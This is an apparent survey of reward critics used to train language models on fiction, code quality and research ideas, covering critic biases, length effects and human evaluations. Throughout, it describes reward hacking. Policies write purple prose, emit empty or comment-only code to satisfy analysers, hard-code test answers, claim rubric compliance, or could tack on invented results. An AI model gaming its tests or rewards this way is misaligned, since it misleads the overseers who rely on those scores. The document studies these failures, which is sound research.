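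The policy, RLCS, started as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on 30 billion tokens of story-related text and then on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Li and colleagues trained it further with the random-reference method from *Writing-Zero*. Human annotators preferred its stories 62.7% of the time over those from a version trained with the same algorithm but with the conventional reward model as the critic. A critic that is wrong in almost a third of cases can still improve a policy, as long as its errors don't consistently favour a feature the policy can reproduce.

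### POLARIS: a structured judge and human reference stories

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) prompts Gemini 3 Flash with a long rubric instead of training a critic, and uses the resulting scores to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The rubric awards up to 100 points for six qualities, such as character depth and narrative arc, and deducts up to 151 for ten faults, such as stock phrases and over-explanation. The judge must support each score with short quotations from the story.

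The training data were 1,388 stories from 100 published anthologies. Gemini wrote a prompt that could have led to each story. For each prompt, the policy writes five stories, and the human one joins the group as a sixth. GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation from the policy's five stories only. The human story's advantage is then

$$A^* = \alpha \, \frac{r^* - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

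where $r^*$ is its score and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the policy's stories score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the human story scores 0.65. The standard deviation is about 0.071, so the human story gets $0.4 \times 0.25/0.071$, or about 1.41, the same as the policy's best story. The update makes the policy more likely to write both.

Rajendhran and colleagues added the human stories because a policy's stories tend to get more and more similar scores, which can stall learning. The method assumes that the judge scores published fiction above the policy's stories. If it scored a human story below the group average, that story's advantage would be negative, and training would push the policy away from human prose.

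GPT-5.4, which was not used in the training, scored the results on the same rubric. The starting model averaged 18.5, a version trained without the human stories 49.7, and POLARIS 52.1. The human stories helped more on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, far longer than any story in training. On those requests, POLARIS scored 44.1 and the version trained without the human stories scored 37.7. The team trained each version only once, so the smaller gap of 2.4 points could be luck. GPT-5.4 also gave its own stories 72.4 and the published human ones 68.7.

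Models trained towards the six qualities in an early rubric exploited it by writing what the researchers call "systematically purple prose", so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. According to GPT-5.4, stock phrases almost disappeared from the final model's stories, but the ornate style remained. On a separate 20-point scale for purple prose, where higher is worse, the starting model scored 15.5, POLARIS 14.5 and GPT-5.4's own stories 6.8. The penalty may have kept the style from getting worse, but human readers still complained of heavy, jargon-filled language.

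### Combining a prose score with hard constraints

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one critic for writing quality and another for the prompt's explicit constraints, since a witty slogan can still exceed its word limit. The first critic is a reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. The second is an LLM judge that lists the constraints, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

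Averaging the two scores with fixed weights can leave a well-written violation above the group average, so that training reinforces it. RLMR instead subtracts a penalty just large enough to prevent this. For $n$ answers, of which $k$ break a constraint, the penalty $\delta$ must satisfy

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\, r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum r_i}{n-k},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the violators and $\gamma$ is how far below the average they must end up. Suppose three answers score 9, 8 and 2, the second breaks a constraint, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$, which turns the scores into 9, 4 and 2. Their mean is 5, and only the first answer gets a positive advantage.

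Liao and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the writing score alone. It reached the highest writing scores during training, but its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, dropped from 83.4% to 80.4%, and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. A model trained only on the constraints wrote worse than it had at the start. RLMR raised IFEval accuracy to 86.7% and the WritingBench score from 6.14 to 7.93.

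### Why answers grow longer

Length bias is a critic's tendency to give longer texts higher scores than their quality deserves. Longer texts often win human comparisons because they contain more detail, so a critic can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Because GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, even a tiny bias can matter. If the stories in a group are equally good, only length separates their scores, and a bonus of 0.001 for every 100 words pushes the policy towards longer stories as hard as a bonus of 0.1 would. When the stories differ in quality, those differences can outweigh the bias.

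The training algorithm can favour length even when the critic does not. Standard GRPO averages the update over the tokens in each answer. If a bad 500-token answer and a bad 2,000-token answer both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.002 in the first and −0.0005 in the second. Training therefore discourages long bad answers less than short ones. Stahl and colleagues avoided this with Dr. GRPO, which drops the averaging over each answer's length, as well as the division by the standard deviation.

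Developers can also adjust the critic or its score. They can train the critic on pairs of similar length, subtract a penalty for each word, or treat a word limit as a hard constraint, as RLMR does. But some stories are better for being longer, and a uniform penalty lowers the score for useful detail as well as padding.

Length corrections can also offset a bias towards short texts. In POLARIS, the judge scored shorter stories too highly because they had fewer sentences to find fault with. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by the square root of the story's length relative to the target, so that a story a quarter as long as requested kept half its reward. They also penalised stories well outside the requested length, but found that training often became unstable when a length penalty dominated the reward. On requests for up to 4,000 words, the final model's stories averaged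 99% of the requested length.

### Loss of variety

Readers may want a hundred different stories, but a critic that scores one at a time has no reason to reward the differences between them. Under a KL penalty with price $\beta$, the policy that maximises the total is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model writes plain and ornate stories equally often, and the critic scores the ornate ones 0.1 higher. With the $\beta$ of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the best policy writes ornate stories $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as often as plain ones, whose share falls from 50% to 8%. Without a penalty, the best policy writes no plain stories. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, but it moves the model toward ornate prose even if readers are evenly split between the styles.

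POLARIS was trained without a KL penalty. Its rubric penalises clichés and a separate term penalises repetition, but both apply to one story at a time, so neither could detect an opening that recurs in every story. One human reader gave a POLARIS wedding speech 5 out of 5 and still remarked that the outputs for that prompt were "generic when viewed side by side". Those outputs came from three different models, so the remark doesn't show that training made POLARIS less varied, though it does show a fault that scores for individual texts miss. Rajendhran and colleagues cite methods with an explicit diversity objective but don't include one in their own reward.

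### Does a trained critic go stale?

Rajendhran and colleagues say they used a prompted judge partly because a trained reward model can "go stale" as the policy's stories become less like the texts the reward model was trained on. Dai and colleagues found this effect in their experiment, where a reward model agreed with its gold model much less often on answers outside its training distribution.

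*POLARIS* doesn't show that a prompted judge avoids the problem. The researchers did not train the same policy against a reward model, and scores were still rising when their runs ended at 160 steps. The judge's weights and rubric are also fixed during a run, so a policy can still drift towards texts that the judge scores wrongly. The purple prose is an example where the rubric was no longer adequate for the stories being scored.

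*CARE* (2026) treats such failures as normal in rubric-based training and updates the rubric as they appear, rewriting criteria that have loopholes and adding criteria for faults the rubric doesn't cover. A rubric can also stop distinguishing between answers. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, and eventually, in 41.2% of groups of eight answers to the same prompt, every answer got full marks. *Writing-Zero*'s random reference keeps the comparison text up to date, but the judge stays the same.

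A prompted judge's clearest advantage is that it is easy to repair. A developer can add a criterion in an afternoon, while repairing a reward model requires new comparisons, usually from people. To test whether one kind of critic becomes unreliable faster during training, researchers could have readers rank stories from the beginning, middle and end of a run, and measure how quickly each critic's agreement with the readers falls.

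### Did human readers confirm the gains?

All four teams had people read some of the results, and the table gives the outcomes for three of the teams. Jia and colleagues report human comparisons for Writing-R1 but not for Writing-Zero. Writing-R1 was trained with the same method as Writing-Zero, but from a model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned.

| Policy | Compared with | Comparisons | Win | Tie | Loss |
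|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 | Its starting model | 166 | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| Writing-R1 | Same start, conventional reward model | 166 | 17% | 72% | 11% |
| RLCS | Its starting model | 300 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| RLCS | Same start, conventional reward model | 300 | 67% | 12% | 21% |
| POLARIS | Its starting model | 40 | 58% | 20% | 23% |
| POLARIS | Qwen model three times its size | 40 | 35% | 33% | 33% |

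Readers preferred each trained policy to its starting model, so training against these critics improved the writing. The evidence that one critic is better than another is weaker. Writing-R1 won 28 comparisons against the version trained with a conventional reward model and lost 18. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance almost one time in five. The margin for RLCS is much larger. People preferred RLMR's answers to those of the policy trained on the writing score alone in 45.5% of comparisons, and to those of the fixed-weight version in 33.5%. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties. The RLMR paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

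LLM judges and human readers can diverge widely, as they did when comparing POLARIS with the larger Qwen model. On one creative-writing benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts imply a win rate of about 70% for POLARIS. Human readers preferred POLARIS 51% of the time, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 61%. Only 24 of the 60 texts they read came from that benchmark, so part of the gap may reflect different prompts.

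The two POLARIS readers had experience in copyediting or freelance writing, and their scores differed by an average of 1.13 points on a five-point scale. One gave a ghost story a 4 and called it "deeply creative", while the other gave it a 1 and wrote that it was not scary and not a ghost story. The story's automatic score was 83 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored the same stories three times and gave nearly the same marks each time. That consistency makes an LLM judge convenient to train against, but any bias in its scoring then pushes the policy the same way at every step.

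## Code quality: scoring what tests cannot see

Unlike fiction, code can be tested. Tests can catch many wrong answers, but only on the inputs their writers thought to include. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that models' pass rates on HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests. Tests also cannot measure readability, maintainability or design, so developers who want to train for those qualities need a critic.

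### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) METR used patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that counts a patch as correct if it passes the tests. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, most of which had passed, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

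The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, problems that better tests might have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

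The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. By September 2026 the best score on the benchmark had reached 97%. When nearly every patch passes, developers can't use the tests to determine which one is better.

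### Scoring code by program analysis

A static analyser inspects code without running it. It can flag unused variables, missing documentation or excessive cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of branching points plus one. Unlike learned critics, static analysers follow fixed rules, but the main training experiments on code quality use them, and a policy can exploit them much as it can exploit a learned critic.

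Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several analysers into one score. Each issue has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor note to 10 for a critical flaw. If the weights add up to $W$, the score is

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}.$$

Code whose only issue has a weight of 1 scores 0.5, and fixing that issue raises the score to 1. Code with a total weight of 20 scores 0.048, and removing a critical flaw raises it only to 0.091. The formula therefore rewards tidying almost clean code far more than repairing dangerous code. An empty file would also score 1, because it has no issues.

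A policy can also raise such scores while making a working program worse. This invented function computes a shipping charge:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express):
    if weight <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
    rate = 9 if express else 5
    return rate * weight
```

Suppose the critic rewards comment density, the share of lines that are comments, and penalises cyclomatic complexity. The policy could write this instead:

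```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express):
    # Set the rate.
    rate = (5, 9)[express]
    # Return the rate times the weight.
    return rate * weight
```

Comment density rises from 0% to 40%, and complexity falls from 3 to 1 because both branches are gone. The two versions return the same charge for positive weights, so both pass a test suite that tries only positive weights. But the second version accepts a weight of −2 and returns a charge of −10. Its comments repeat the code, and the reader has to work out that `express` selects a rate from the pair because Python treats false as 0 and true as 1.

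Studies of real code also suggest that such scores are weak guides to quality. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human- and AI-written functions in which complexity measures carried little information once the researchers controlled for code size. In another study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied CodeQL, a widely used analyser.

### Training against an analyser

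Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, found in early experiments that a model rewarded only for passing an analyser learned to produce empty code or nothing but comments. Their method, REAL, therefore adds a reward for passing tests:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the analyser finds no defects and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of tests passed, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Code that doesn't run gets −1. For maintainability, the analyser was MyPy, which checks the labels stating what type of value each part of a Python program expects. The table gives results on 519 programming problems for models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

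| Model | Reward | Passes all tests | Passes analyser | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None (before training) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B | Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B | Analyser only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B | Both (REAL) | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B | None (before training) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B | Analyser only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
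| 7B | Both (REAL) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

When the analyser was the only reward, the small model almost stopped solving problems, but the larger one kept nearly all of its ability. For a model that can already solve a problem, adding type annotations may be as easy as writing nothing. So a quality-only reward doesn't always lead to empty programs, though it does nothing to discourage them.

On a set of database tasks, training on tests alone cut the share of the 7B model's programs that the analyser judged safe from SQL injection, a common attack, from 88% to 6%.

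The same tool that supplied the reward also measured the gains in the "passes analyser" column. These gains show that the models learned to satisfy a type checker, which is useful to maintainers, but they provide little evidence about naming, structure or design.

Robeyns and Aitchison did ask people. They trained three small models with GRPO on 200 generated Python problems. The reward gave a weight of 0.2 to correct formatting, 0.3 to passing tests and 0.5 to their quality score. All three models scored higher on quality than versions trained without the quality term. The average share of tests passed rose from 0.57 to 0.69 for a Qwen model, barely changed for a Llama model, and fell from 0.31 to 0.22 for OLMo, the smallest.

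Expert raters then saw pairs of solutions from the two Qwen versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the quality-trained version's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is good evidence that the analyser's score reflected something people value. However, the raters only read short pieces of code and did not have to modify them later. Qwen's correctness also improved more than the other models', which may have influenced the raters' choices.

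### Why a correctness term does not close the gap

A test-based reward rules out empty programs only if it has enough weight. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's weights, a neatly formatted stub that fails every test but has no quality issues earns 0.2 for format and 0.5 for quality, a total of 0.70. A program that passes every test but has one medium-severity issue, with a weight of 2.5, gets a quality score of 0.29 and earns about 0.64, so training would favour the stub.

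Giving the tests more weight would fix this example, but it has no effect when every program in a GRPO group passes all the tests. The correctness term is then the same for every program, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight on quality, just as it magnifies a tiny length bias among equally good stories. On every problem the policy reliably solves, the update is the same as if quality were the only reward, however small its weight. The tests still lower the reward of programs that fail them, but only the critic's score distinguishes the two shipping functions, and it is higher for the worse one.

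A policy can also exploit the tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. Such a program gets the full correctness reward, and it may also get a good complexity score, since a table of stored answers needs few branches. Kadam reports that GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks on a benchmark built to detect this behaviour.

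### Critics that read the code

Unlike an analyser that counts features, a learned critic could in principle detect a useless comment or a misleading name. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. Many pairs came from GitHub, where developers save each change with a short description. If a change was meant to improve readability, the later version counted as more readable. The models learned five criteria, including correctness, security, and readability and maintainability, and a prompt can specify which one to apply.

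The largest Themis model picked the better version in 87.6% of readability pairs, compared with 75.5% for the best earlier reward model. Training on correctness alone did not carry over well to readability. An 8-billion-parameter version trained only on correctness pairs chose correctly in 90% of correctness comparisons but only 62% of readability ones.

About nine in ten of the readability test pairs were mined from GitHub in a similar way to the training pairs, though from different projects and later dates. The result therefore mainly shows that Themis can predict which way developers edit code. If those edits tend to add comments or type labels, the critic may have learned to reward those features wherever they appear. The largest model also scored 81% to 83% on pairs altered with tricks that fool judges, but those pairs tested correctness, not readability. Paul and colleagues did not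 train a policy against Themis.

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes Code Quality Score, Meta's LLM judge of code changes. One model lists possible issues in a change, a second scores each issue from 0 to 10, and the system drops those with low scores. To test it, the team collected about 80 changes with issues that at least two engineers had agreed on.

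| Reviewer | Precision (share of reported issues on the agreed list) | Recall (share of agreed issues found) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 32.8% | 22.5% |
| Full Code Quality Score system | 78.2% | 1.2% |

The three frontier models had low precision even though the engineers built the list from issues those models had proposed, which should have favoured them. The full system was far more precise, but its recall was only 1.2%. The list held roughly 160 to 320 issues, at two to four per change, so the system found about two to four of them. Its 78.2% precision is therefore based on very few cases.

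Wong and colleagues chose this balance because developers mind false alarms more than missed issues. About 60% of developers' ratings of the deployed system are positive. But the system would make a poor reward, because a policy could write almost any flawed code without losing points. The scoring model also agreed with developers' thumbs-up or thumbs-down only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

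Rubrics give a judge more specific questions. In the method of Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent first explores the project, then writes criteria for a good patch. They cover whether the edits are small and well placed, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and whether it should run properly. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3, a judge marks it as met ($s_i = 1$) or unmet ($s_i = 0$), and the patch scores

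$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With 16 criteria and an average weight of 2, a patch that fails only one "must-have" criterion, with a weight of 3, still scores 29/32, or 0.91. A serious fault can therefore lower the score only slightly unless several criteria detect it.

Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to choose the best of 16 patches that a Qwen coding model wrote for each issue. The chosen patches resolved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 50.2% for the strongest alternative and 39.6% for a random choice. But "resolved" means the patch passed hidden tests, so the improvement is in correctness.

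To see what the rubrics add beyond tests, the researchers examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubrics. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because they identified a patch that had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise unhelpful. If a developer trained a policy on these scores, the unhelpful criteria would push it towards arbitrary details. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so its classification is not an independent check.

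### Measuring gains with the training instrument

If a policy learns to exploit an analyser, that analyser will score its code as better. Yet Kadam found that researchers often measure gains with the tool that supplied the training signal, as Yao and colleagues did with REAL. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other than correctness and the one they aimed to improve.

Kadam also re-ran ten techniques on four models, with best-of-n as the baseline. One technique was reinforcement learning on a mix of test and analyser rewards, much like REAL. The fine-tuning methods and a method that repeatedly feeds analyser reports back to the model clearly beat best-of-n only on the number of issues their own analysers counted. The gains did not carry over to other measures of complexity, LLM judges' scores or security tests.

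The independent measures also have problems. In one study that Kadam cites, LLM judges' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. LLM judges can also have a length bias, while rewards based only on an analyser push policies towards short or empty code. Kadam found no study of code that controls for length when training on a judge's readability scores.

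Learned readability critics are used even less often in training. The review counts five studies that train with a reward model to improve readability. No well-documented study appears to have trained a policy against a readability critic like Themis and then checked the results with independent measures.

One such measure is how well the code handles a further change. Kadam describes a study in which some AI pipelines wrote code that scored high on maintainability but became less correct when the requirements changed. In SlopCodeBench, a benchmark where AI agents repeatedly extend their own programs, the code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs. Agents instructed to write good code started with cleaner code, but it deteriorated just as fast.

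## Research judgment: critics of ideas and plans

The only way to fully test a research idea is to carry it out, which can take months, and the idea's importance may not be clear for years. Developers who want to train models to propose research therefore need a critic that can score an idea from its description.

Experts often disagree about such descriptions. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 105 computer science researchers to compare AI-written research proposals in pairs. The researchers could prefer either proposal, call a tie or reject both. Two researchers who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Peer reviewers often disagree too. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between reviewers had a kappa of only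 0.17. Expert scores are noisy and would be slow to collect for every idea, so developers have trained critics on citation counts, the contents of published papers, and the ratings of a single researcher.

### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers had more citations. They drew 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers, matching each pair by field and period so that the critic could not succeed by favouring older papers or busier fields. The critic read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked a paper. Because citation counts determined the correct answer, the team could train the critic itself with a verifiable reward, using GRPO with 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one.

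On 1,000 new pairs of papers, the 30-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6%. A pick counted only if it was right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The lead over GPT-5.4 is only 11 pairs, too few to show which is better, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science. Scientific Judge did about as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It also predicted which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores, with 88.5% accuracy.

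Tong and colleagues checked whether the critic had only learned to recognise well-known research groups or popular topics. They tested it on pairs linked to the same faculty member and on pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so these cues can't explain the whole gain.

The team then used a 4-billion-parameter version, which had scored 77.3%, to train an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. Given a published paper, this policy writes the title and abstract of a follow-up study. For each paper it produces a group of $G$ ideas, and the critic compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

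$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{G-1},$$

where $w_i$ is the number of other ideas in the group that idea $i$ beats. If four ideas win three, two, one and no comparisons, they earn 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. *Writing-Zero* compared each text with only one random sibling, which takes 7 comparisons for a group of eight. A full round-robin takes 28, but the reward then depends less on the luck of the draw.

Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. The reward curve therefore can't show whether the policy is improving, let alone whether it is exploiting the critic. To find out, a developer has to compare the policy with a fixed opponent.

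Tong and colleagues compared the trained models' ideas with those of the untrained policy and had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which had more potential impact. The 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker won on 81.5% of 200 papers. A version whose critic was an ordinary Qwen model with no citation training won on 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on citation data.

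No human researchers compared the ideas, so the 81.5% win rate shows only that LLMs preferred the trained policy's ideas, and researchers might not. When Chen and colleagues tested 14 LLM judges against their experts' choices, most scored below 70%, and the best reached 72.56% on overall quality. (This measure differs from the one for agreement between experts, so the two figures are not comparable.) The judges had particular trouble with feasibility, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that LLMs miss weak methods in plausible-sounding ideas. A vote among three LLMs can cancel out their individual errors, but it would not correct this weakness if all three share it.

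### How a policy could exploit a citation critic

None of these experiments tested whether a policy can game a citation critic, but there are reasons to expect it.

A critic trained on abstracts of finished work may reward invented results when it scores proposals. In a real abstract, a sentence reporting that a method halved the error rate is evidence that it did, so the critic can learn to value such sentences. The policy can write the same sentence in a proposal, before anyone has run the experiment.

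The critic may also reward popularity. In an example from Tong and colleagues, Scientific Judge correctly predicts that a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm will collect more citations than one on generating training data. Its reasoning cites the topic, "citation momentum" and the lasting appeal of optimisation algorithms. These are sensible grounds for predicting citations, but a policy trained against such a critic could learn to attach every idea to a fashionable topic, or present it as a general-purpose algorithm, without proposing better research. Matching the training pairs by field doesn't prevent this, because follow-ups to the same paper can still differ in how fashionable they are.

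Over time, citation counts could become less reliable. Researchers can already raise their counts by citing their own and each other's work, and AI systems that write papers could do so on a much larger scale. Critics trained on those counts would then favour the kind of work these systems cite.

Gong and colleagues object to citations for other reasons. Citations build up over years and depend partly on the venue's prestige and the authors' networks, neither of which reviewers can use to judge a new idea. Instead, they trained their critics on the tier of the journal that published each paper. They also reduced every paper to its research question and theoretical framing, which removes any reward for invented results.

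Gong and colleagues' critics sorted short research pitches into four journal tiers. On 120 pitches in management research, the best critic was right 59.2% of the time. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties, and guessing would give 25%. So a model can learn to predict a pitch's journal tier more accurately than editors can. But journal tier is only a proxy for quality, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, and a policy trained against such a critic might learn to imitate the kinds of questions top journals publish.

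### Rubrics extracted from papers

Citation counts and journal tiers don't show what makes a research plan sound. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a Meta study, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tried to learn this from the papers themselves. For each paper, one LLM wrote up to three research goals, each with a reference solution and 15 criteria for a good plan. A second LLM cut the criteria to 10 and selected the best set. This produced 6,872 training goals from accepted machine-learning papers.

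The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded it. The copy was no more capable than the policy at the start of training, but it had an easier task because it could consult the criteria and the reference solution. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and making efficient use of money and effort. The reward was

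$$r = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{total criteria}} - p,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets 7 of 10 criteria therefore earns 0.7 at 740 words and −0.3 at 760. The team added the limit because plans grew much longer in early runs. Besides benefiting from length bias, a longer plan has more chances to meet each criterion.

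To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and the original model for 100 goals. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal and had 45 minutes each, or 225 hours in total.

| Question | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is more thorough and robust? | 72.5% |
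| Which would lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans averaged 7.89 out of 10, and the original model's averaged 7.31. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the original's on only 2. The overall preference for the trained model would produce almost the same result even without any consensus on individual plans. If each expert had independently favoured the trained model with a probability of 70% on every goal, all three would have chosen it on about 34 goals and the original on about 3. The study is good evidence that the trained model is better on average, but it doesn't show that experts agree on which of its plans are good.

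Goel and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader, score the plans as a reference. The frozen copy's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from Claude's. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which the researchers think may have fooled the copy. They therefore used the version of the model from step 100 for their main tests.

Stopping there limited overoptimization of the total score, but not of every quality. On efficient use of money and effort, the frozen copy's scores rose while Claude's fell. An overall score can keep improving while one of its components gets worse. In the experts' assessment, the feasibility of the step-100 model's plans had already declined.

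For medical research and other fields, the team relied on a jury of three LLMs. A model trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, according to the jury's scores. The model may have learned general habits of good planning, such as checking for alternative explanations. It may also have learned which features of a plan LLM graders score highly, which would carry over between fields just as well. The jury's scores can't distinguish between these two explanations, and its agreement with the experts on the machine-learning plans had a kappa of only 0.297.

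### When the question gives away the criteria

A rubric can also reward a plan for repeating the research goal. In one example from Goel and colleagues, the goal is a framework that is fully automated and scales to many tools, and two of the ten rubric criteria require those same properties.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave an LLM each question with its criteria and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. The LLM selected 31.29% of the criteria in Meta's machine-learning set and 34.10% in Meta's arXiv set. With ten criteria per goal, a policy might therefore meet about three by paraphrasing the question.

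Such criteria are still useful, because a plan that ignores a stated requirement is a bad plan. In Meta's method, a plan that only restates the requirements should also fail the general guidelines for lack of detail, if the grader applies them strictly. The leakage figures show how much reward a policy might get by paraphrasing, not how much any policy did get.

PaperGym reduces the overlap by using different parts of each paper. An LLM writes the question from the paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. It then drafts some criteria from the question and others from the answer, and keeps the ten most important. The share of criteria that an LLM could infer from the question fell to 3.73%. But criteria based on one team's method may penalise a different plan that would work equally well.

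The researchers trained one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this data and another on RubricHub Science, a different set of rubrics. For each goal, an LLM judge chose the best of three plans, one from each trained model and one from the untrained model. It picked the PaperGym model's plan 58.1% of the time, the RubricHub model's 28.2% and the untrained model's 13.7%. The two datasets differ in many ways besides leakage, so the result doesn't show how much the separation helped. No human experts took part.

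### Learning one researcher's taste

If researchers disagree about what makes a good idea, a developer can train a separate critic for each of them. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two PhD researchers and three LLMs rate the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. It then trained a reward model on each rater's scores and tested the five models on 80 requests kept out of training. The table shows how often three of the models ranked two ideas in the same order as their rater.

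| Rater | Model trained on PhD 1 | Model trained on PhD 2 | Model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.7% | 60.0% | 91.7% |

Each reward model predicted its own rater's preferences better than the other models did, but for PhD 1 the advantage over the other person's model was only two points. Gu and colleagues had also used these 80 requests to choose which version of each reward model to keep, which favours the model trained on the ratings of the person being predicted. The model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted the two people's preferences little better than guessing, or worse. Part of this gap may exist because the models trained on LLM ratings also read a literature review. Even so, these results give little reason to substitute an LLM's taste for a particular researcher's.

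The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained separately against each reward model. Gu and colleagues added two safeguards against exploitation. In the first, neutral rewriting, a frozen LLM rewrites each idea in plain language, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty while trying to keep the scientific content. The reward model scores the rewritten version, and GRPO updates the policy on the original text. If the rewriter works well, modest and boastful descriptions of the same idea get the same score, so boasting doesn't increase the policy's reward.

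The second safeguard is a quality judge, a frozen LLM that scores the original text from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward is

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{4 - s_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}},$$

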